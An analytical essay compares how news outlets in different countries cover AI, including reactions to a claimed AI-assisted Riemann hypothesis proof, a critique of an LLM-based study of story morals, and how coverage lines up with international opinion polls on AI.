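Chinese experts insisted on human credit. Yau compared AI to the microscope and the telescope, and argued that when people direct an AI, the main contribution is theirs. On state television, in CCTV News' *黎曼猜想，被AI“证明”之后* (2026) ("After AI 'proved' the Riemann hypothesis"), Liu Ruochuan, the dean of mathematics at Peking University, stressed that AI had not done the work alone. They don't seem to have been playing down an American machine, since Liu praised Alpöge, an employee of the American company that built it, and Science and Technology Daily had printed much the same argument about AlphaGo in 2016, under a headline saying that people win if the machine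 wins.

Yau took a national angle when he discussed remedies. He told Science and Technology Daily that a few American companies hold the most powerful computing resources for AI research and restrict Chinese scholars' access to some of them, and that fixing this would take action at the national level. He also called the moment a chance for Chinese mathematics to catch up, and told China Youth Daily that the chance would pass in an instant. This is a mild form of the race frame that dominated American coverage of DeepSeek, in which China is again behind.

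The Huawei score would be a better test, because the company was Chinese. If Science and Technology Daily credited Huawei's machine or China in July and the human mathematician in November, that would look like national bias. Western coverage needs the same check in reverse. AFP's July headline, "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest", names neither China nor the companies. It looks more like a story of people against machines than of a national contest. This matches AFP's November coverage of Anthropic's result, which credited "an AI". China Youth Daily gave OpenAI's 722 manuscripts a single paragraph, which names the company but doesn't mention its nationality. These three examples are weak evidence against the idea that news outlets assign credit by nationality.

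### Which mathematicians readers heard

Editors working in English, Spanish and German each summed up the mood with a pair of emotions. *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in the English edition of the Korean-American paper The Korea Daily, used "excitement and resignation", Libertad Digital wrote of euphoria and vertigo, and Euronews in German wrote of jubilation and worry. Readers could learn from these pairs that mathematicians had mixed feelings, but not what worried them.

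Some Chinese news outlets reported mathematicians' reservations. Xu told China Science Daily that he wasn't sure how many original ideas of historic importance the proof contained. Maynard told Science and Technology Daily that nobody yet knew how to publish such work or how to judge young mathematicians, and that the uncertainty was unsettling. Yicai reported that 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, had signed a statement in September arguing that AI companies' goals did not match those of mathematics, which seeks understanding as well as answers. It also reported an old bet in which Yau had doubted that AI could prove such a conjecture within five years. China Youth Daily quoted Yau's enthusiastic comments at length but did not mention the bet.

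Other outlets reported only parts of the criticism. Danshi Hack, citing Nature, repeated a complaint by Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal that Alpöge should have put his explanation in order before publishing. On the French programmers' site Developpez.com, the headline of *Un mathématicien d'Anthropic affirme avoir prouvé l'hypothèse de Riemann* mentioned the tension between AI companies and mathematicians. Reporters in Germany, South Korea and China noted that the proof came out the day after Anthropic's listing. China Science Daily added that Alpöge himself had called the timing terrible.

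News coverage could also present the proof's length as a problem in one country and as work to be done in another. Written out, the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. The three German regional papers introduced this with the words "the problem" and told readers that humans could not follow the proof. Yau called it wordy and expected mathematicians to understand it fully within five years. Maynard imagined AI condensing it so that people could then work out the main idea.

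A second proof posted that day also received uneven coverage. Alessandro Masullo had worked without AI for 12 years on the 940-page manuscript, which Ravi Vakil of Stanford put online. Danshi Hack mentioned it as another proposed proof awaiting verification. Science and Technology Daily and China Youth Daily reported that readers using AI found problems in it a few hours after it was posted. Both newspapers thus showed AI being used to check human work as well as to write proofs.

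## Whether North American news is more worried about AI

The 31 headlines about the Riemann proof are too few to show whether one region's press worries more than another's. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared thousands of articles from 2022 to 2024 and found that North American newspapers drew cautionary lessons from AI stories more often than English-language outlets in China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman attribute most of this difference to a general habit of negative reporting in North America, not to special concern about AI. The evidence for that habit is weaker than it looks, because part of it comes from an adjustment that removes some of the worry the habit is supposed to explain. Other studies support the regional difference, though British newspapers seem to share the American caution.

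### The moral of the story

Piper and Pearman searched twelve outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles. Many mentioned AI only in passing, and some were about Air India. They asked GPT-4o for the three central topics of each article and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them. They also drew 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region for comparison. In the abstract they describe all 12,924 articles as being about AI, but the 4,000 comparison articles are not.

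| Region | Outlets, with number of AI articles | Total |
|---|---|---|
| North America | The Wall Street Journal (1,112), The New York Times (721), The Washington Post (570), The Globe and Mail (429) | 2,832 |
| India | The Times of India (1,766), Hindustan Times (902), The Hindu (499) | 3,167 |
| China | South China Morning Post (986), China Daily (700) | 1,686 |
| Middle East | The National (638), Gulf News (376), Al Jazeera English (225) | 1,239 |

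GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then each read every article, stated its moral in one sentence, and picked up to three keywords from that sentence. For a hypothetical story about a hospital that stops using a diagnostic program after it misses several tumours, the moral might be that hospitals should test such programs before relying on them, and the keywords might be "caution" and "responsibility". A moral in this sense covers roughly what Entman called the moral judgement and the remedy, but not the problem or its cause.

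The morals of North American stories were more likely than those from other regions to produce the keywords "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", and less likely to produce "development", "prosperity", "progress" and "cooperation". Piper and Pearman listed 13 cautionary words and counted how often a story's keywords included at least one. Their published coefficients imply rates of about 58 percent in North America, 47 percent in the Middle East, 42 percent in India and 39 percent in China. North America's rate is on average 15.1 percentage points higher than those of the other regions.

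The word list is a bit crude. It includes "trust" and "security", which could easily appear in a story praising a reliable product. It also leaves out "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", four of the words most typical of the North American stories, so the count may understate how unusual those stories are.

By the same coefficients, Gemini gave a cautionary keyword to about 67 percent of the North American AI stories, and GPT-4o gave one to about 49 percent of the same stories. That gap is larger than the gap between the regions. Each model on its own still put North America ahead, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

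Coverage can also be cautious without being worried. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed 208 articles from the year before the generative AI boom. The articles came from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, three of Piper and Pearman's four North American newspapers. Their tone was already cautious, though more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, and they dwelt more on everyday uses than on speculative futures. A reporter who doubts a vendor's claims isn't necessarily afraid of the product, yet a story whose moral is that buyers should demand transparency would count as cautionary.

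### Gloomy about AI or gloomy about everything

The models also labelled each story negative, neutral or positive. Piper and Pearman report the table's North American figures and its lowest and highest figures for the other regions. The remaining two, 14.3 and 21.6, are calculated from their coefficients.

| Region | AI stories labelled negative | Comparison stories labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
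| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China | 12.8% | 24.5% |
| Middle East | 14.7% | 21.6% |
| India | 14.3% | 14.9% |

North American newspapers were more than twice as likely as the others to cover AI negatively. But they were even more negative in the comparison stories, which is the best evidence that they have a general habit of negative coverage. If American and Canadian journalists were especially worried about AI, the gap between their coverage and that of other regions should be larger for AI stories. Measured against the average of the other three regions, the gap is about 19 points for AI stories and 20 points for the comparison stories. However, the gap with India is smaller for AI (19 points) than for the comparison stories (26), while the gap with China is larger for AI (20 against 16), so a general habit explains the gap with India better than the gap with China.

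Even in North America, two thirds of the AI stories were neutral or positive, so these newspapers are worried only by comparison.

I'd trust the 40.8 percent less than the other figures, for two reasons.

Every comparison story turned up in a search for "AI", so they are not a sample of ordinary news. They are reports that mention AI in passing, plus stories about accidents, such as the Air India ones. The tone question is also a problem, because both versions that Piper and Pearman print ask how the story represents AI, not how gloomy the story is. If the models answered that question for the comparison stories, the 40.8 percent doesn't measure general negativity.

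The models seem to have judged the whole story anyway. A passing mention of AI should usually get the label "neutral", yet neutral labels were rarer among the comparison stories than among the AI stories, at about 31 against 42 percent in North America and 18 against 35 percent in China. If so, the regional gaps in the second column do reflect general tone, but the two columns measure different things, so we can't safely conclude that North American papers are more favorable to AI than to other subjects.

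The tone labels were sensitive to small changes in the instructions, too. Piper and Pearman used eight versions of the instructions and assigned them at random. In one, the models got the question before the article. In another, they got a statement that they were expert interpreters of stories, then the article, then the same question. The coefficients imply that switching from the first of these versions to the second lowers the negative share of North American AI stories from about 39 to 28 percent. Random assignment keeps this from distorting the comparison between regions, but the 33.1 percent is an average over versions that gave quite different results.

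### What the adjustment removes

Piper and Pearman's other argument for a general habit is statistical. They first estimated how likely a story was to have a cautionary keyword, using this equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + region + model + prompt

Here p is the probability of at least one cautionary keyword, a is a constant, and the other terms raise or lower the odds according to where the story appeared, which model read it and what instructions the model had. They then added a term for the story's tone, so that the region term compares only stories of the same tone. This reduced the gap between North America and the other regions from 15.1 to 5.0 points. The gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

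An invented example shows why a fall like this is hard to interpret. Newspapers in country A publish 1,000 stories about AI, 400 of them negative. Newspapers in country B also publish 1,000, 100 of them negative. In both countries, 90 percent of the negative stories and 30 percent of the others carry a cautionary moral. Country A then has 540 cautionary stories and country B has 360, a gap of 18 percentage points. If we compare only stories of the same tone, the gap is zero. But newspapers in country A still publish four times as many negative stories, which may be what we mean by being more worried about AI.

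The overlap is worse because the same two models judged both the tone and the moral from the same text. A model that reads a story as critical of AI will tend to label the tone negative and also choose a keyword such as "risk". In the published results, a North American story read by Gemini with the first set of instructions has an estimated 77 percent chance of a cautionary keyword if the tone is negative and 39 percent if it is positive.

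The regression also includes only AI stories, so it can't show how North American newspapers cover anything else. In the abstract, Piper and Pearman write that a broader negativity bias "largely" explains the pattern, but in the body of the paper they call the relationship an association and concede that this kind of analysis can't establish causes. A fairer adjustment would have people or a different model rate each newspaper's tone on unrelated subjects, although twelve outlets are too few for a precise answer.

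The remaining 5.0 points reflect less caution in the Chinese papers and, to a smaller extent, the Indian ones, more than unusual caution in North America. Among stories of the same tone, the Middle Eastern outlets were about as likely as the North American ones to draw a cautionary moral (p = 0.77 for the difference). Compared with the North American outlets, the odds were about a fifth lower in the Indian papers and a third lower in the Chinese ones.

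### Britain, Europe and the rest

Piper and Pearman call North American coverage "uniquely" cautious, but they included no outlet from Britain, continental Europe, Australia or Latin America.

They cite one earlier study that also found North American news more negative than that of other regions. In *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Ittefaq, Zain and colleagues (2025) compared 38,787 articles published in twelve countries from 2010 to 2023. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, and the team used older computational methods rather than language models. The agreement between the two studies is therefore unlikely to come from how GPT-4o or Gemini interprets news articles.

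British newspapers look much like American ones in the studies that include them. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, which compares newspapers in Britain, the United States, China and India, found the British and American papers more dystopian, focusing on lost jobs and misinformation. The Chinese and Indian papers were more utopian and stressed technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. Wang, Downey and Yang (2023) had already compared British, Chinese and Indian newspapers, but they included no American paper, so their study can't show whether worry about AI is particular to North American news or common to English-language news.

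Bárbara Mota found a wider division in 6,829 articles published from 2010 to 2024 by six newspapers from the richer Global North and six from the Global South. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026), a notice about the work, the two groups told fundamentally different stories about AI, and the countries with the most to lose from automation placed the greatest hopes in it. Mota links this to the countries' different stages in adopting AI. If that is right, wealth may matter more than anything specific to North American journalism.

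The media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets and found European coverage more cautious than that of other regions, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. About two thirds of coverage in the Americas, Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as transforming the whole economy, compared with half in Europe. Nearly 60 percent of European coverage treated AI's risks as medium or high, against about 40 percent in the Middle East and Africa.

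This is weaker evidence against Piper and Pearman than it seems. Carma groups the United States with countries such as Brazil as the "Americas", and a story that says AI will transform the economy by eliminating office work is not optimistic. Carma also sells media analysis to companies and has published less about its methods than an academic study would. Still, any test of whether North America is unusual needs to include European newspapers.

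Region may not be the best way to group newspapers. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, found that descriptions of AI as having a mind varied more by outlet and editorial culture than by region. This finding is about anthropomorphism rather than worry, but it is a good reason to be careful about generalizing from two newspapers to a whole region.

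In all of these comparisons, the American or British newspapers were gloomier about AI than the Chinese or Indian ones.

### Export editions

The Chinese news in Piper and Pearman's study comes from two English-language newspapers. China Daily is aimed at readers abroad, and the South China Morning Post is based in Hong Kong. Most people in mainland China read neither.

China Daily tries to reach audiences abroad through partnerships as well as its choice of language. The China Media Project describes the paper's efforts to partner with foreign government ministries, think tanks and universities. China Daily also leads a state-backed network of media organisations in South and Southeast Asia, more than ninety of which have promised to share content and resources. Favourable stories about Chinese technology are useful for this outreach, whatever editors print at home.

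The cleanest comparison of a domestic and an export newspaper concerns a summit rather than AI. In *Xi–Biden Summit coverage*, Zhang and Shaw examined how People's Daily and China Daily covered the November 2023 meeting between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. Both papers reflect Communist Party policy, yet they framed the same meeting differently for domestic and foreign readers. The intended audience could also change how a newspaper frames AI.

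Researchers can't simply correct for this, because a newspaper's edition for foreign readers isn't always calmer than its domestic one. People's Daily, for example, covered DeepSeek more dramatically in Italian than in Chinese.

The domestic press also varies widely, from the confident commentaries in People's Daily to the darker ones in Caixin Weekly. So the 39 percent of Chinese stories with cautionary morals could be too high for the party press and too low for commercial magazines. Piper and Pearman left out China Daily in one of their checks and found that it doesn't produce the gap by itself, but the only "Chinese" paper left in that check was from Hong Kong.

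The Middle Eastern group has a similar weakness. Two newspapers from the United Arab Emirates supplied 82 percent of its AI articles, and none of its three outlets publishes those articles in Arabic. The Indian papers do write for readers at home, but only those who read English. Piper and Pearman say story morals work across languages, so researchers could repeat the study with Caixin, People's Daily and newspapers in Arabic and Hindi.

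### Which risks each press names

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o picked out 12,385 that reported some harm from AI, summarised 36,793 harms, and sorted them into seven categories from a risk catalogue compiled at MIT. Its F1 score was 0.90 on 300 harms that people had also sorted. The table gives the share of each country's harm-reporting articles that mentioned four of the categories. These shares measure which risks a country's outlets name, not how worried the outlets are.

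| Risk | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | Israel | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 24.2% | 25.9% | 15.5% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 18.9% | 15.4% | 16.4% |

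American and British outlets were within about a point of each other on three of the four risks. The exception was deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, which American outlets mentioned less than outlets in any of the other five countries. South African outlets wrote most about inequality and economic harm. Indian outlets wrote least about discrimination, which fits the hopeful Indian coverage in the other studies. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why South African and Israeli outlets wrote so much about discrimination, but they didn't test this.

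They could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links. Their results therefore describe freely available news, whereas Piper and Pearman's North American articles came from large, mostly paywalled newspapers.

American outlets also differed by political leaning. Allaham and colleagues used Media Bias Fact Check ratings to divide 69 of them into five groups from left to right. The group furthest to the right mentioned deliberate misuse in 43.1 percent of its articles and discrimination in 36.1 percent, both higher than any country's average. It mentioned social and economic harm in only 25.7 percent, compared with 40.2 percent in the centre-right group.

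A single figure for American worry averages over very different stories, even under the same label. In outlets on the right, misuse often meant the government making AI "woke", and discrimination meant bias against conservatives or Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour. In outlets on the left, misuse meant spreading far-right conspiracy theories, and discrimination meant mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, or the arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had wrongly matched to a carjacking. Outlets on the right also wrote about AI escaping control or wiping out humanity, while those on the left wrote about guardrails that users could easily break.

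The large American newspapers also wrote about other risks. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on 300 articles from The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, found eight main frames, including misuse, work, environmental damage and whether the AI boom was a bubble. Among the North American articles that Piper and Pearman studied, those about politics were the most negative, and those about media, entertainment and law also leaned negative. Articles about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive.

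According to Middle East AI News, Saudi media focused on automation, decision-making tools and investment, and rated the risks low to medium. The four Spanish, French, Belgian and Portuguese newspapers from January 2024 put manipulation of public opinion first.

Rankings like these depend on how researchers group the risks. The six-country study includes environmental damage in its top-ranked category. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same team, covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries and puts environmental damage in its own category, which ranks last of six, just behind threats to human existence.

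Fewer than one in ten articles in the six-country study mentioned the risk of people depending too much on AI or giving up decisions to it, though the share reached 10.8 percent in Britain. Carma found that loss of human control became the leading reason for distrust in AI coverage during 2025. Both the six-country study and Piper and Pearman's study include only earlier articles.

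## Whether coverage goes with public opinion

News coverage of AI matches public opinion only loosely. American newspapers are among the most cautious about AI, and in polls Americans are among the people most worried about it. But Brazilians are almost as worried, although product launches and AI at work fill much of their news. South Koreans, who went through the "AlphaGo shock", were the least worried of the 25 publics that the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025. The American case alone doesn't show whether the press has frightened its readers or editors print what worried readers want, and hardly anyone has measured how reading the news affects a person's view of AI.

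### What the pollsters asked

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew report, has the best data for comparing countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through an online panel in Australia. It surveyed 5,023 Americans in June. Both surveys asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel", and the possible answers were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows eight of the 25 countries. The last column gives the share who trust their own country to regulate AI effectively.

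| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 44% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 36% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 57% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 3% | 55% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% | 6% | 50% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 41% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 89% |
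| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 55% |

Unlike Pew, the polling company Ipsos surveyed China for its yearly AI Monitor, which asks people whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), an average of 53 percent of people across 30 countries agreed with that statement, and 52 percent said they were excited. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because people could agree with both statements, whereas Pew asked people to weigh one feeling against the other.

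Ipsos surveyed those 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Its Chinese figures may not appear in its own publications, but it supplied them for the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement, and fewer than half of the respondents in each country were nervous. Ipsos has since published a 2026 edition covering 32 countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that an average of 50 percent of people in that edition were nervous, compared with 62 percent in Britain, where only 29 percent were excited.

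*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports the largest of these surveys. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, including China, and was mostly about trust and use. Fifty-eight percent of employees said they used AI at work at least semi-regularly. In China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, more than 80 percent did, and trust in AI was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half of employees used it regularly, and between 40 and 48 percent trusted it.

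Gillespie's team interviewed people online, and Stanford HAI warns that such samples lean towards the young, urban and educated in emerging economies. The Nigerian sample, for example, was more urban and better educated than the country's population. The team says the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education, but no adjustment can account for the opinions of people who are never online. Ipsos also relies mainly on online interviews, which have the same drawback in poorer countries.

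In India, it matters a great deal who is surveyed. More than 80 percent of the Indian employees in the Melbourne sample regularly used AI at work. Pew, interviewing people at home, found that only 46 percent of Indian adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and a quarter did not answer its question about concern and excitement. Ipsos recorded a 14-point rise in nervousness in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest in any country it surveyed. Readers of The Times of India's English edition are probably more like the people Ipsos surveyed than the people Pew interviewed, so comparing Indian newspapers with Pew's low figure for concern means comparing one group's news with another group's opinions.

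Even country rankings can differ between pollsters. Ipsos found that Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI less than any other public did, at 31 percent. In Pew's survey, 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to do it, and five other publics were more distrustful. The Greeks were the most distrustful, with only 22 percent trusting their country to regulate AI.

### Two headlines in one week

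In September 2026, Pew reported that its new survey of 37 countries had found pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality, and growing concern in some places (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Five days later, Gallup published its own survey of 37 countries and summed up the results as optimism outweighing concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). The news site Semafor reported that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of Gallup's countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

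Someone can like using a chatbot and still expect it to eliminate jobs, so polls that ask different questions can disagree and both be right. Pew's question about feelings also produces gloomier results than Gallup's. In 2025, people who were mainly concerned about AI outnumbered those who were mainly excited in all of the 25 countries Pew surveyed except Israel and South Korea. Researchers therefore have no single measure of public worry to compare with the percentage of negative headlines.

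The two pollsters agree more about where people are worried than about the level of worry. Gallup found high levels in Western countries, and Pew found worry especially widespread in high-income countries. Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were also more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income countries. A comparison with news coverage should use the order of the countries rather than the absolute levels.

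### Concern beside coverage

This comparison starts with Piper and Pearman's four regions because the same two language models judged all the articles. The table shows the share of AI stories from 2022 to 2024 that had a cautionary moral, next to Pew's figures for 2025.

| Region | Cautionary stories | Mainly concerned | Do the outlets and the survey match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 58% | United States 50%, Canada 45% | Yes |
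| Middle East | 47% | Turkey 26%, Israel 21% | No, the outlets are from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar |
| India | 42% | 19% | Partly, since the newspapers are in English |
| China | 39% | No data | No, the newspapers are an export edition and a Hong Kong daily |

The countries that have data in both columns seem to be in the same order in each. If Chinese people turned out to be the least concerned, as Ipsos's findings on excitement suggest they might, the two orders would match completely.

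Even a perfect match between the order of coverage and the order of public concern would be weak evidence of a link. Four regions can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so if coverage and opinion were unrelated, the two orders would still match about 4 percent of the time. There are also several surveys to choose from, and with three independent surveys, the chance that at least one gives a perfect match is 12 percent. With only the three regions that Pew covers, however loosely, a perfect match would occur by luck one time in six.

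The match also depends on whether people who gave no answer are counted. Leaving them out raises India's share to 26 percent and Israel's to 25 percent, which reverses their order.

The six countries in the study of AI harms by Allaham and colleagues make a fairer test, because Pew surveyed all of them. A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Between Pew's concern figures and the share of harm stories that mention a given risk, it works out as follows:

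- misinformation: 0.83
- social, economic and environmental harm: 0.54
- deliberate misuse: −0.03
- discrimination and toxic content: −0.14

Of the four correlations between coverage and public opinion, only the one for misinformation is strong, and the other three range from moderate to nothing. A correlation that strong would arise by chance only about once in 34 tries, but testing four makes such a result more likely. South African outlets wrote the most about economic harm, but South Africans are less concerned than the median public.

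Comparisons between countries also cast doubt on a link between coverage and public opinion. American and British coverage is much alike, yet 50 percent of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, against 39 percent of Britons. Brazilian journalists write a great deal about big technology companies and their products, yet the share of Brazilians who were mainly concerned was only two points lower than the American share.

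There is also some evidence of a gap between the press and its audience in Latin America. The 2023 Latin American AI Index, compiled by Chile's national AI centre, put optimism about AI at 42 percent in news outlets and 23 percent on social media. If newspapers simply shaped or reflected the public's mood, the two figures should be closer. However, people who post about AI are a small and probably opinionated part of the public, and people are more likely to post when they are unhappy than when they are content. Pew's survey results are consistent with a gap, as only 10 percent of Brazilians and 13 percent of Mexicans and Argentines were mainly excited about AI, but they aren't directly comparable with the index because Pew asked people how they felt and the index measured the tone of texts.

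### South Korea after the shock

If alarming coverage had a lasting effect on public opinion, it should be easiest to see in South Korea. Nine years after Lee Sedol's defeat, Pew found that 16 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share in any country it surveyed. Another 22 percent were mainly excited, and only Israel had a higher share. Stanford HAI also reports that more than 60 percent of South Koreans expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67 percent of Americans expect the opposite.

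South Korea's low figure for concern partly reflects how many people chose the middle answer. Sixty-one percent said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, more than anywhere else. Adding people who gave that answer to those who were mainly concerned gives 77 percent in South Korea, the same as in Spain, and 88 percent in the United States. This shrinks the gap between South Koreans and Americans from 34 points to 11.

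A lack of lasting alarm doesn't show that the coverage had no effect. Nobody asked Pew's question in South Korea in 2016, and concern may have jumped in March of that year and then faded. The "shock" may also have had effects other than fear, since it became an argument for investing in AI, and Korean headlines over the next five years were mostly about products. People who heard for years that AI was a national task would plausibly end up with the mixture of worry and hope that Pew found. That mixture is consistent with a link between coverage and opinion, but South Koreans benefiting from the technology industry could explain it just as well.

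### The same countries over time

Comparing a country with itself over time removes many of the differences between countries, such as language and press habits. In the United States, concern about AI and worried coverage of it rose together. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in June 2025. Pew Research Center found a share of 52 percent in a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, but a two-point change in a year could be sampling error.

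In Europe, opinion of AI improved as coverage focused more on its dangers. Ryazanov and colleagues found that popular news sites, including British ones, linked AI with danger far more often after ChatGPT's release. Yet between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who told Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 5 points in Britain, 10 in France and 12 in Germany. Nervousness and optimism can also rise together. Worldwide, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while the share who were nervous rose by two or three points.

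In most of the Asian publics that Pew surveyed before December 2020, majorities already thought AI was good for society, according to Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020). Asian newspapers' cheerful coverage of ChatGPT came later, so it can't have created this optimism, though it may have sustained it.

### Readers and the news

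Under agenda-setting theory, heavy coverage should make more people aware of AI, whether or not it changes how they feel about it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53 percent of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12 percent of Kenyans. Across countries, that share has a correlation of 0.81 with income per person.

The relationship between awareness of AI and concern about it depends on whether one compares countries or people. Across Pew's 25 countries, concern is somewhat higher where more people have heard a lot about AI. The correlation is about 0.36, which could be chance with so few countries. Within many of those countries, however, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39 percent of them were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little.

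Neither conclusion would be safe, because people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be young, male, educated and constantly online, and young people and heavy internet users are more enthusiastic about it anyway. Pew also didn't ask where people had heard about AI. Some may have heard a lot about it from friends or through using chatbots without ever reading a newspaper article on the subject.

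*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviews 251 studies of public attitudes. Nearly 60 percent of the studies are surveys. About 31 are survey experiments, in which researchers vary what different people see before they answer, and only about eight analyse news media. Most of the survey evidence is correlational, and the findings are mixed. The review cites a large international comparison in which people who often followed science news trusted AI more, and another study suggesting that negative or exaggerated portrayals in popular media heighten worry. Both could be true, because science pages and popular films describe AI quite differently. The link between science news and trust may also exist because people who already like technology choose to read about it.

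The experiments in the review come closer to showing cause and effect, but the two most relevant ones are about medicine and didn't use news articles. In one American experiment, telling people that AI was better than doctors at diagnosis did not raise their trust in it. Trust rose sharply when researchers offered people a choice between the AI and a human doctor and strongly nudged them towards the AI. In the other experiment, visitors to a state fair had more confidence in an AI diagnosis if they had been given some indication that AI could make one. The first result suggests that favourable information alone does little. The second suggests that a small change in description can matter.

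The state fair study had 264 participants, all passersby. If the researchers had split them into two equal groups, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 17 percentage points or more. A single headline's effect is likely much smaller, so a study of this size would usually miss it and would probably overestimate any effect it did find.

Sanguinetti and Palomo treated anthropomorphism as a source of anxiety when they built their index of headlines, but it may not worry readers. The review cites an American study in which people who thought ChatGPT more sentient had more favourable attitudes towards AI. This doesn't prove that human-like descriptions reassure anyone, because people who enjoy a chatbot may come to see a mind in it. But an index that scores such descriptions as alarming needs evidence that they alarm readers.

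### Money, trust and use

Pollsters and researchers offer several explanations other than the press for national differences in opinion, and the most popular is economic. Ipsos says that excitement seems tied to people's economic outlook. In June, GZERO Media (2026) described a poll by the research company Public First that found a growing gap between countries, with worry in advanced economies about white-collar and entry-level jobs. People in a fast-growing economy have reason to expect that a new technology will benefit them, while people with comfortable office jobs have more to lose from it.

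Pew's 2025 figures only weakly support the idea that people in richer countries worry more about AI. The average share who were mainly concerned was 36 percent in the 16 high-income countries and 32 percent in the nine middle-income ones. Many people in the middle-income countries gave no answer, and among those who answered, the averages were 37 and 35 percent. The share in high-income countries ranged from 16 percent in South Korea to 50 percent in Italy and the United States. Brazilians were much more worried than Japanese people, although Brazil is much poorer. Pew's 2026 survey covered more countries and found a clearer difference between income groups, so income probably explains some of the variation, but it can't explain all of it.

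Trust in government is a better predictor of concern about AI. Across the 25 countries, the share of adults who are mainly concerned tends to be lower where more adults trust their own country to regulate AI (a correlation of about −0.5). Without India and Greece, the two extremes of trust, the correlation weakens to −0.35. The pattern also appears among individuals. In 19 countries, people who were excited about AI were more likely than the concerned to trust their country to regulate it, by 35 points in Greece and 12 in Indonesia. The direction of cause is unclear, because people who think AI is harmless can easily believe that their government will manage it. There are also exceptions. Australia has more trust than Japan (65 percent against 41) but also more concern (49 percent against 28).

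The review also reports that people with experience of AI tend to trust it more, and Gillespie's team found the highest trust where the most employees used it. But Stanford HAI points out that, among whole populations, AI use is higher in richer countries, where people are more worried about it. The Gillespie finding may describe well-connected office workers in Lagos and Mumbai better than it describes Nigeria and India as a whole.

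The views of American AI experts also suggest that something besides the news strongly affects opinion. Stanford HAI compares two Pew surveys from 2024, one of 1,013 experts and one of 5,410 ordinary adults. Seventy-three percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public, though both groups live in the same country and have much the same newspapers available. The experts know more about AI, use it more, and earn their living from it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from that of self-interest.

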